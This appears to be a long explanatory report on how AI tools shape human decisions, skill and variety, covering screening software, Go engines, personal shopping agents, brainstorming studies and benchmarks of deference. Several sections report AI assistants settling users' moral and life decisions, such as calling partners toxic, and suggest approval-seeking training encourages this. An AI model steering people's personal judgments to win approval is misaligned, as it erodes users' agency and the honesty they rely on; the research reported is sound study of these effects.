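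The software labelled examinations as normal when it rated them very unlikely to show cancer, and radiologists spent less time on these. It also had a safety net for examinations that a radiologist judged unsuspicious but the software rated highly suspicious. An alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

The safety net followed much the same sequence as the one the FDA approved in 1998, but it interrupted far less often. It triggered in 1.5 per cent of the AI group's examinations, whereas the older software in Gilbert and colleagues' study had marked 64 per cent. The 3,959 alerts contributed to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 19 examinations with an alert, which is often enough to make an alert worth taking seriously. In the calculation for 1,000 women, the older software placed about 2,500 false marks for each cancer that the radiologist had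 missed.

PRAIM wasn't randomised, and radiologists may have chosen to use the AI for examinations that differed from the rest. The researchers adjusted for this statistically but couldn't rule out all such differences. The published results also don't include interval cancers, so they don't show how many cancers went undetected in the examinations labelled normal.

### Who has to look

US regulations still require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, so they would have to change before AI could clear some examinations without a radiologist. In 2025, the UK government announced the EDITH trial to test several AI systems with almost 700,000 women.

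The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions automation bias by name. It requires providers of high-risk AI, which includes much medical software, to enable the people who oversee it to remain aware of the bias and to override the system. This duty was due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it by a year. Awareness of the bias may not help much if people can't tell when the software is failing, as some of the readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study couldn't.

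### Colonoscopy without the AI

None of these studies tested how well doctors work when the AI is switched off again, but a 2025 study of colonoscopy did. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the video and draws a box around possible adenomas. Randomised trials have generally found that doctors detect more adenomas while they use it.

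Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI to detect polyps during colonoscopies at the end of 2021. Afterwards, the doctors did some colonoscopies with the AI and some without. The researchers compared those done without it to colonoscopies from the three months before it was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they were already experienced at searching unaided.

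Budzyń and colleagues suggested that doctors who got used to the boxes had become less motivated and less focused when working without them. This might be deskilling within a few months, much faster than the loss Casner and colleagues suspected in airline pilots after years of automated flying, or it might be a change of habit that a doctor could reverse in a week. The study can't show which.

Critics pointed to a heavier workload as another possible cause, since tired or hurried doctors would also find fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without it. The detection rate with AI was 25.3 per cent, lower than the rate without it before the software arrived, which suggests that something besides lost skill had changed. The patients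 may also have been different, since the researchers didn't randomly assign them to the periods before and after.

A randomised study could settle whether using the software changes how well doctors work without it. It would give some doctors the software for several months, leave others without it, and then test both groups unaided. Breast screening needs a similar study. Radiologists in MASAI kept in practice because they still had to judge every woman's images, but they saw a risk score on the screen and did about half as many readings. The trial didn't measure how well they read without the score afterwards.

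## Go engines and human play

Professional Go players study for months with engines, programs that play far better than any human. Tournament rules forbid using an engine during a match, so players have to choose their moves using what they have learned from it. The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial were never tested without their software after months of working with it.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move, but a player can capture an opponent's stones by surrounding them. Each player tries to enclose more of the board than the other.

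In March 2016, Google DeepMind's engine AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Players couldn't use AlphaGo, but in February 2017 an update to the program Leela gave the public an engine that was better than the best humans. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) gives a later version of AlphaGo's rating as 5,185, while no human has exceeded 3,900. The rating formula predicts that a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against that version.

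### What an engine shows

Before engines, players learned new strategies by studying top players' tournament games and discussing them with each other, according to *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020). One respected player's opinion could therefore lead everybody to abandon an option. Beheim describes how Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised the eighth move of a popular opening in 1996. Players had been winning a respectable share of their games with it, but it soon disappeared from professional play.

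A Go engine lets a player check her teacher's verdict on a move. It suggests three to five moves, with a win probability for each and the five to ten moves likely to follow (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023, *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*). She can also try a move of her own and see the best reply, though the engine doesn't give reasons for its evaluations. If the engine's top move has a 52 per cent chance of winning and a move her teacher always dismissed has 51, she has a new option to consider. If the dismissed move has 40, her teacher was probably right.

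Teachers used to warn students against invading a corner early at its 3-3 point, on the third line from each edge, because the opponent gains strength towards the centre in return. Engines rated the invasion favourably, and professionals now play it routinely.

The engine's estimates can be badly wrong, though. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur, beat a leading engine in 14 of 15 games by slowly encircling a group of its stones, a threat it did not detect. Another program had found this weakness by playing more than a million games against the engine. Pelrine learned the method from that program and used it without a computer's help.

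### Better moves without help

Choi and colleagues measured how professionals' play changed after Leela's release. They had an engine evaluate the first 30 moves of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019 and compared the win probability of each move with that of the engine's best alternative. For example, a player who chose a 49 per cent move when a 52 per cent one was available lost three percentage points of win probability.

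Before the release, players lost an average of 2.47 points per move. Over a player's 15 opening moves, this added up to about 37 points, although the opponent was making similar mistakes. After the release, the average loss per move fell by 0.76 points, or about 30 per cent. Large errors, which cut a player's chance of winning by ten points or more, became about a third less common.

Almost any professional could use an engine after February 2017, so the researchers had no clean control group. They compared groups that had probably used engines to different degrees. Players under 27 improved more than older players, by 0.20 to 0.27 points per move. Chinese and South Korean players improved more than Japanese players, who had less exposure to engines.

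A natural experiment in the South Korean army gives more direct evidence. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports that Go players in the army, who had no access to the new engines, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Military service may have held the soldiers back in other ways, but the result fits the rest of the evidence.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) concluded in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* that professional Go players began to play more like an engine once they could see how it evaluated positions, not when they could see only its moves.

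### Copying the engine or finding new moves

Players could have improved simply by memorising the engine's moves. Minkyu Shin and three colleagues examined this possibility in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023, using more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. To compare each move with what an engine would have done, they used the engine to generate 58 billion alternative game patterns, about 10,000 per move.

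The quality of professional Go players' decisions changed little for decades, then rose markedly after superhuman engines arrived. About 40 per cent of the improvement came from moves that matched the engine's choice, which players could have memorised. The other 60 per cent came from moves that differed from the engine's choice but were better than the moves players used to make.

Shin and his colleagues also studied novel moves, meaning those that had not occurred before in the archive. Every game eventually leaves the known sequences, but after the engines arrived, novel moves became more frequent and became associated with better decisions. The researchers suggest that engines prompted players to break with tradition and explore.

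That 60 per cent may include some copying. An engine displays several good moves, so a player may have memorised its second choice, or the first choice of a different engine. But agreement with an engine doesn't prove copying. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites a replay of human games from the last 300 years, in which players' moves matched an engine's more and more often. The match rate rose steeply after 2017, but players had been moving towards the engine's style long before Go engines existed.

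Choi and colleagues' data suggest that players memorised a good deal in the opening. Younger players' use of the engine's top suggestion rose by 3.1 percentage points more than older players' did, but their use of its top five suggestions rose by only 1.8 points more. Their use of the moves ranked second to fifth therefore fell relative to older players'. Players who had learned only general principles would probably have played more of those moves too.

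The younger players' extra gain was also much smaller later in the game. It averaged 0.20 points per move over the first 30 moves but only 0.05 over the first 180, which works out to about 0.02 for moves 31 to 180. Part of the drop may come from games that were already decided, where even a poor move makes little difference. But the drop is also consistent with players being able to prepare an opening at home and having to work out the rest for themselves.

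### The same few corners

A player can make a novel move without making play more varied overall. Suppose ten players each use a different old opening one year, and all ten switch to the same new one the next. Every player has tried something new, but the group has gone from ten openings to one.

Something similar happened in the corners of the board, where Go players have developed standard sequences called joseki over centuries. In *The dual edges of AI* (2025), Choi, Kang and colleagues tracked these sequences in professional games from 2003 to 2021, defining each as the first eight alternating moves in a corner.

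| Corner sequences in professional games | Before Leela | Peak after Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the four most common | 8–13% | 37% |
| Share of the later favourite | About 0% | 18.7% |
| Concentration index | About 0.005 | About 0.05 |

The concentration index is the sum of the squared shares of all the sequences, which equals the chance that two corners picked at random follow the same sequence. It rose from about one in 200 before Leela to one in 20 afterwards, so variety fell from the equivalent of 200 equally common sequences to the equivalent of 20.

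The strongest players converged most. In 2021, ten sequences made up 66.8 per cent of those that the top tenth of players used, compared with 52.6 per cent for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that the best players understood the engine's ideas well enough to handle what came next. Before the engines, these players also had nobody better to learn from. In the earlier study, however, the weakest players improved the quality of their moves slightly more than the strongest did.

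These findings are compatible with the increase in novelty that Shin and his colleagues found. With only 20 sequences for each of the board's four corners, players would have 160,000 combinations, before counting the order in which they fill the corners. That is more than the 118,348 games Beheim analysed. Players can therefore use familiar sequences in every corner and still soon reach a position nobody has seen before.

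Beheim measured the spread of choices in the first two moves of the game. Players since 1600 have used 256 pairs of opening moves, but so unevenly that the entropy is only about 3.5 bits, equivalent to an even choice among 11. Diversity was lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory, and rose moderately when engines arrived. The mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018 and then settled, but no new family of openings appeared.

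The decline before 2012 came as a few very large communities of players replaced many small ones, so Go players were becoming more alike even without superhuman engines. After the engines arrived, players chose their first two moves from a slightly wider range, but the continuations of one of the most popular openings became less varied, much as the corner sequences did.

Players lost variety but gained corner sequences that give both sides a more even chance than the old ones did. They may also have lost something that win probability doesn't measure. Beheim points out that engines play only to win, regardless of elegance or excitement.

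### Lessons from chess

Chess players had computers to train with decades earlier. In their study of move quality, Choi and colleagues compare their results with those of Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka, who found that training with a computer improved chess players' results only if the players were weaker than the computer. Gaessler and Piezunka used the fact that Western European players could buy chess computers from 1977 and Soviet players only from 1989. In Go, even the strongest professionals improved, presumably because the engines were better than all of them. A 2015 version of Crazy Stone, an older Go program that played far below professional level, brought no measurable improvement.

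The early chess computers also suggested only one move, without the probabilities and alternatives that a Go engine displays. Modern chess engines show much more, yet Beheim notes that chess openings have changed only gradually. One reason may be that human players had already found good ones. AlphaZero, a DeepMind engine that learned chess without using human games, came to choose many of the same openings.

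AlphaZero also plays in ways that human experts don't, and players can't learn the idea behind a move from a win probability. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such ideas from the engine and teach them to people.

The researchers looked for concepts in the numbers that AlphaZero's neural network computes as it evaluates a position. In each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero selected with lines it had evaluated and rejected. They then searched for simple patterns in the numbers that were consistently stronger along the selected line, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept.

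To test whether each candidate concept could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They discarded 97.6 per cent of the candidates at this stage, then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because patterns from human games could describe them just as well.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the remaining concepts. They solved chess puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, and then retreated the bishop to the same square. The weakness later made it worthwhile to give up the queen for two less valuable pieces.

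| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before and 47 per cent afterwards. They improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error looks too small, because with this mix of gains and losses it should be at least 0.3 if each concept counts separately.

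The experiment also had no control group studying ordinary puzzles. The grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to it. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

A solution counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. The grandmasters may have gained more ideas to consider, but the scores measure how far their choices moved toward one engine's. If every grandmaster learned the same lessons, each could have more options while their choices as a group became less varied.

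### Where the variety went

Choi and colleagues found that Go professionals now spend less time during a match on the standard corner sequences and more on the later stages. A player who has worked out her opening at home can save her thinking time for positions that no engine has prepared her for. In that sense, engines have moved some decisions to later in the game.

The middle of the game has changed too. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. They had an engine predict who would control each point at the end of the game, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups of stones and contested areas changed together. When many change at once, the position has high "tension", and a single move can affect several fights.

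Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began to rise around 2008, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. It has since stayed above its old level and close to that of engines. Cerioli and colleagues attribute the rise to learning from AI and link its start to early programs such as Crazy Stone. That link is doubtful if even the 2015 version of Crazy Stone didn't help professionals find better moves, so engines explain the surge after 2016 more convincingly than the start of the rise.

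Players who leave more of the board unsettled probably have more plausible moves to consider each turn. But this does not mean that different players will choose different moves, because ten players could all leave the same areas unsettled and then play the same move.

Engines therefore reduced the variety of players' choices in the corners, where players can memorise what to do, but had little effect on variety in the first two moves. Whether variety increased later in the game is unknown. By the middle of the game almost every position is unique, with or without engines, so researchers can't find out by counting repeated positions. They would have to show the same unfamiliar position to many players, some trained with engines and some not, and compare their moves.

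## AI assistants and agents

Professional Go players can't use an engine during a match, but people can consult AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at any time and about almost anything, from a tax form to a divorce. These assistants run on large language models, which companies train on enormous amounts of text and then train to follow instructions. An agent is a language model that can also use tools, such as a web browser or an e-mail account, and work through many steps by itself.

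Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, explains the difference between a chatbot and an agent using the example of an e-mail from a colleague. A chatbot can help the user draft a reply, while an agent could in theory receive the message, work out what the user might want to say, and send the answer.

### Answers, options and actions

When a man asks an AI for help with a broken washing machine, the level of automation on the ten-level scale depends on his request.

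| His request | What he gets | Level |
|---|---|---|
| "What could I do?" | Four options: repair it, buy a used one, buy a new one, or use a laundrette | 3 |
| "Should I repair it?" | One recommendation | 4 |
| "Order a new one, but check with me first" | A full basket that needs his approval | 5 |
| "Buy any good one under £400" | A message that a machine will arrive on Tuesday | 7 |

If he only asks how long the warranty lasts, the AI finds information and he still makes the whole decision.

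Most earlier tools worked at a level their designers chose. With a language model, the user's wording often determines the level. A person who asks "should I" usually sees fewer options than one who asks "what could I", and probably didn't think about the difference.

The company that builds an agent can also decide how much the agent involves people. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents work with people, varies the level of involvement. In its fully automated setting, the agent has nobody to ask. In the "equal partnership" setting, it can request clarification, feedback or approval, and a person controls actions with medium or high risk. A stricter setting involves the person at a lower level of risk.

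### Who decides what in one purchase

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, two personal agents for the general public, appeared in the United States in September 2026. Both can act through accounts that the user connects. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent keeps working after the user closes the app and asks for approval before it sends an e-mail or buys something. In November OpenAI added a way for Dots to pay. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*).

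In an invented example, a woman asks her agent for size 44 running shoes for her brother's birthday, for less than $120, by Friday.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether to buy shoes at all | She does |
| What matters | She does for size, price and date, and the agent fills in the rest |
| Which shops to search | The agent, among the shops that admit agents |
| Which shoes to compare and which to drop | The agent |
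| Which pair, seller and delivery to propose | The agent |
| Which card to use, and whether to pay | She does |

The shopper makes the first and last decisions, and the agent makes most of those in between. If 60 pairs of shoes meet her conditions, she sees only one unless she asks for more. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) points out that a total can look plausible even if the shoes are the wrong size, so she has to check the item, the seller and the delivery date herself. Muse logs its actions and lets people watch or take over its browser, so she could find out which shoes it dropped, but only if she looks. For those smaller choices, the agent works at about level 8.

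Some companies block AI agents, which narrows the choices an agent can offer. Amazon stops agents from buying on its site, and United Airlines announced in November that it would block them from booking tickets. A shopper who relies on an agent may never learn that a shop it couldn't use was selling something cheaper.

Azhar (2026), in *Your agent, whose interests?*, warns that such agents, if they work, will stand between people and everything they buy, and sees a possible conflict of interest. Meta earns most of its money from advertising. It promises that Muse doesn't share conversations with its advertising systems, but the promise doesn't cover how Muse ranks shops.

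An agent can also give people choices they would not otherwise have had. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. Few people keep checking the price of a television they already own, but the agent detects the drop, checks whether the shop refunds the difference, and starts the request once the user approves.

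The approval step may not last. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or periods. The user would then be like the pension fund's trader, who sets a price cap in the morning and learns later what the algorithm bought. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money. Yet Muse soon became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the US, so people are at least curious.

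### Work that nobody would have done

The best case that AI widens choice is that people use it to do work they would otherwise have left undone. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025), the company that makes Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. They estimated that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. This work included nice-to-have data dashboards, small tools, tedious documentation, and experiments that would not have been worth doing by hand. They used Claude in about 59 per cent of their work, so these additions would make up roughly 16 per cent of everything they did.

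The 27 per cent is a rough figure. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked people to choose between bands, the lowest being 0 to 20 per cent. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of the bands, someone who had done nothing new still counted as 10 per cent. The respondents also worked for Anthropic, which sells the product, and few people are good at judging what they would have done without it. The models they used are now far out of date, so the share could be much higher today.

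The interviews show more clearly how people's options changed. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once, each trying a different approach to the same problem. A backend engineer, who normally works on the parts of a program that users don't see, built a complicated user interface that impressed the company's designers. Most people did the high-level planning themselves, and more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

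Over six months, design and planning grew from 1 to 10 per cent of the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. One engineer compared this change to the way he came to rely on Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and later for his daily commute. If it suggests a different way, he said, he takes it and will "just trust that it considered all options", so he no longer considers them himself.

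Other users also value the wider range. The Decoder's *Claude survey* reports on 81,000 Claude users. Among those who described a specific effect on their productivity, 48 per cent named new abilities as the main benefit and 40 per cent named speed. Respondents probably like Claude more than most users do.

In a controlled experiment in 2024, Emma Wiles and colleagues gave data science tasks to consultants at Boston Consulting Group who were not data scientists. On a task that required writing code to clean up data, those with ChatGPT scored 86 per cent as high as professional data scientists, 49 percentage points better than those without it. ChatGPT gave consultants the option of doing a job they would otherwise have had to hand to a specialist.

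### Nine castles with the same name

In an early experiment on AI and variety, published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some wrote unaided, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Readers who didn't know which stories had AI help rated those written with up to five ideas as about 8 per cent more novel than the unaided ones. The weaker writers gained most. But the stories written with AI ideas resembled each other more.

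Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, reanalysed data from Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung and found a similar drawback, that ideas produced with ChatGPT were less diverse. Lee and Chung had asked people for ideas, such as gifts or new uses for household items, and found that those with ChatGPT came up with more creative ones. Each person submitted a single idea, which Lee and Chung rated on its own, while Meincke and his colleagues compared the ideas with one another.

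Across five experiments, ChatGPT significantly reduced the diversity of ideas in 37 of 45 comparisons. The most striking case was a task in which people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94 per cent of the ideas from people with ChatGPT overlapped with somebody else's, while the ideas of people without it were all unique. Nine people with ChatGPT independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

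Some of these comparisons may exaggerate the difference. Researchers often measure similarity by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, show that embeddings respond to wording as well as meaning. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit scored only 0.37, where 1 is identical, because they used different words. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71 because the model's descriptions of both mentioned sensors and apps. However, nine toys with the same name are evidence of similarity that doesn't depend on embeddings.

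### More options each, less variety together

Each person can have more options while the group's choices become less varied. Suppose eight café owners in one town each want a new autumn drink. Unaided, each thinks of two drinks and picks one, and no two owners think of the same drink. Then all eight ask an assistant, which gives them the same five suggestions. Five owners choose the first suggestion, a maple latte, one chooses the second, and two keep their own idea.

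| | Without the assistant | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks each owner considers | 2 | 7 |
| Drinks all the owners consider between them | 16 | 21 |
| Different drinks on sale | 8 | 4 |
| Entropy of their choices | 3 bits | 1.55 bits |

Every owner has more to choose from and may well have picked a better drink. But no owner can tell from their own café alone that the town has four new drinks when it could have had eight, or that the five cafés with maple lattes are competing for the same customers.

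The result would be worse if the owners stopped thinking of their own drinks. Each would consider the same five drinks, still more than before, but all eight owners together would consider only those five, down from 16.

### The topics scientists study

In science, AI seems to have advanced individual careers while narrowing research as a whole. In a 2026 *Nature* study, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, using a language model they had trained to recognise papers whose researchers had used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.6 per cent smaller range of topics, and papers that built on the same work engaged with each other 22 per cent less.

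The benefits to individual scientists may partly reflect who adopts AI, since ambitious or well-funded researchers probably try new methods first. The narrowing is small, and it can't come mainly from chatbots, because the papers go back to 1980 and most of the AI in them is older machine learning. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists towards questions with plenty of data, much as the engineer with the pipe felt drawn to whatever her program made easy. The café owners' case was different because they got the same suggestions.

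### How to get the variety back

Deng and colleagues separate two causes of repetitive ideas from language models. The first is that a model blends together what it learned from millions of people, so a hundred fresh conversations start with similar ideas. People's ideas differ because each person knows only a small part of what there is to know. A birdwatcher asked to invent a fitness product, for example, might think of an app that plans hikes around bird migration. The second cause is fixation within a single conversation, which also happens to designers after they see an example. After a model has suggested one device that tracks progress, it tends to suggest more of them.

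Deng and colleagues tested a remedy for each cause. They had people and models each produce ten ideas for fitness products, and sorted the ideas by meaning to avoid the trouble with embeddings. To make conversations differ from each other, they gave the model the persona of an ordinary person, such as a college student who loves Zumba. This worked but strengthened the fixation within each conversation. To reduce the fixation, they had the model write short titles, revise them to be more different, and only then write out the ideas. Together, the two remedies made the model's ideas more diverse than people's. The main results come from GPT-4o, an old model, but the researchers repeated the experiment with newer ones.

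This undermines the view that language models must make everyone think alike, but somebody has to apply the remedies. A café owner who wants one good drink gains nothing by asking for unusual suggestions, even if the town would benefit.

Personal agents might give different users different suggestions without being asked to, because what they remember about each user could work like a persona. But each user might then get variations on what they already like. A café owner, for example, might get five ideas similar to their existing tastes. Choices would then vary more across owners, while each owner would have a narrower set of options. Nobody appears to have tested this.

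Meincke and colleagues offer simpler advice in a Knowledge at Wharton article. They recommend that people vary their prompts, try several models, and start with their own ideas before using AI. Even small changes to a prompt, which take almost no effort, can make the answers more varied.

The type of model also matters. In a 2024 study, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He asked people to write essays with one of two language models. Essays became significantly more alike with the model trained on human feedback, but not with the one trained only to continue text.

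Seeing AI ideas can also make a group's ideas more diverse. In one study, more than 800 people from over 40 countries read example ideas and then wrote their own. Those who saw many ideas from ChatGPT produced a more diverse collection than those who saw only other people's, though their individual ideas were no more creative. Everyone in this study had to write their own idea, whereas the people who invented toys could have ChatGPT write theirs, which may explain the opposite result.

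### Asking the AI who is right

An inventor loses little by having the same idea for a toy as someone else, but the stakes are higher when someone asks an AI whether to leave their husband. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied how often people hand over judgments of this kind, using 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. No researcher read the conversations. A small model first removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical, and a larger model rated the rest on scales from none to severe, two of which concern decisions.

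| Rating | Judgments about values | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | The AI helps users clarify their own values | Users stay in full control, and the AI helps with technical or minor tasks |
| Mild | Users occasionally ask for the AI's opinion | Users ask for direction on small decisions, such as when to send a message |
| Moderate | Users regularly let the AI settle what is right or wrong | Users delegate some important decisions |
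| Severe | Users systematically hand over moral judgment | Users hand over many decisions in many areas of life |

Severe cases of each kind occurred at rates between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The researchers grouped 7,883 conversations rated moderate or severe for values and 13,172 for actions. If these were all the conversations with such ratings, they made up about 0.5 and 0.9 per cent of the sample, respectively.

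The researchers also rated whether the AI might give users false beliefs. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe on at least one of the three scales, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Conversations about software made up some 40 per cent of all use.

In typical cases, users asked "am I wrong" or "what should I do", and the AI told them that a partner was toxic or that they should leave. Others asked the AI to write messages to people they were dating and sent them word for word, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges. A few came back with regrets, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about one in 5,600. They regard this as a minimum, because most people who regret a message don't return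 to tell the chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95 per cent of the ratings were within one level of those given by human readers. This isn't a very demanding test on a four-level scale, since two random ratings would be that close 62.5 per cent of the time. The first model also discarded about a tenth of the conversations that should have counted. Anthropic used its own models to rate conversations with its own product, though it had no obvious reason to publish results that made it look bad.

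Asking for a verdict isn't necessarily a loss. People have always asked friends and priests what to do, and Sharma and colleagues say that deference isn't harmful in itself. Some users may have already made up their minds and wanted a second opinion. A single conversation can't show what they thought before it or did after it.

Users seem to like these conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe ratings got more approval than average. They also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine. Training models to earn approval may therefore teach them to decide for people.

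### Do models leave the decision to the user?

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how models respond when users try to hand over a decision. It tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour, with 500 questions for each behaviour. One model wrote the questions, and another graded the answers by deducting points from ten for each fault.

| Behaviour | What the test question contains | Average score |
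|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | A request that lacks crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | An odd preference, such as for palindromes, that conflicts with money or another ordinary benefit | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | One false statement among many true ones | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | A plea to make a major life decision for the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | A request for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
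| Maintain social boundaries | A request to be the user's partner or adviser | 33.0% |

In the test on important decisions, users gave a reason the model should choose for them, such as stress, and promised to do whatever it said. The typical model hesitated, then recommended something. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5 per cent on this test and xAI's averaged 17.8 per cent. But on odd preferences, xAI's models scored 52.0 per cent and Anthropic's scored 25.1 per cent, the lowest of any company. Models that readily object to users' requests may also object to their odd preferences.

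The scores depend on what one thinks a helpful assistant should do. If a man has weighed two job offers for a month and wants somebody to pick one, a refusal may only prolong his distress. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge such objections and warn developers not to use the scores as a target. Human graders' scores also varied a good deal, differing more from one another than the grading model's scores differed from the human average.

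Better models did not consistently score higher. The newest models tested scored 62 to 81 per cent on asking clarifying questions, while a dozen older ones scored below 10. That is good news for the woman buying shoes, whose agent should ask about width before choosing a pair. But some Claude models from 2024 scored around 90 per cent on social boundaries, while their 2025 successors scored between 12 and 24. All of these models are now old, and companies can evidently change such behaviour a lot between versions.

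### Learning to program with help

People who use AI for work they don't know well also need to notice when it does that work badly. A security engineer in Anthropic's survey described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", something a talented beginner might propose. It took experience to see the problem. Several of his colleagues worried that they were losing the practice that builds such experience, as airline pilots lost practice in navigation.

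In January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published an experiment on whether people learn a new skill while an AI helps them with it. They recruited 52 programmers, mostly junior, who knew Python but not a particular library (a collection of ready-made code). All had to complete two tasks with the library, and half could use an AI assistant able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without help.

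The programmers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill needed to check an AI's work. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, and that difference was not statistically significant, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The consultants studied by Wiles and colleagues did far better with ChatGPT but showed no lasting gain in technical knowledge once they had to work without it.

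The experiment covered about an hour of work with one library. It can't show whether programmers who rely on AI for years fall further behind, or whether they will need this knowledge if agents soon find the errors too. Today's agents can already write and test far longer programs than the assistant in the experiment could.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter as much as whether they had it. Those who used it to write all the code or find their errors averaged less than 40 per cent on the quiz. Those who asked it to explain the code, or asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, averaged 65 per cent or more, about the same as people without AI. But each group had only a few people, and because they chose how to work, those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

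## Designs meant to keep people choosing, and how they fared in tests

The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment could use their assistant however they liked, and those who had it write all the code learned little. A designer can build a tool that requires people to do part of the thinking or makes that thinking easier. Researchers have tested several such designs, first with older decision aids and more recently with language models.

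### Answering before seeing the advice

One design shows the advice only after the person has given an answer, as the FDA required for computer-aided detection. Researchers classify it as a cognitive forcing function, which is anything that interrupts a quick judgment to make someone think it through.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. The forcing designs required participants to answer before seeing the suggestion, with the option to change their answer afterwards, to wait 30 seconds for it, or to click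 a button to see it.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it on questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

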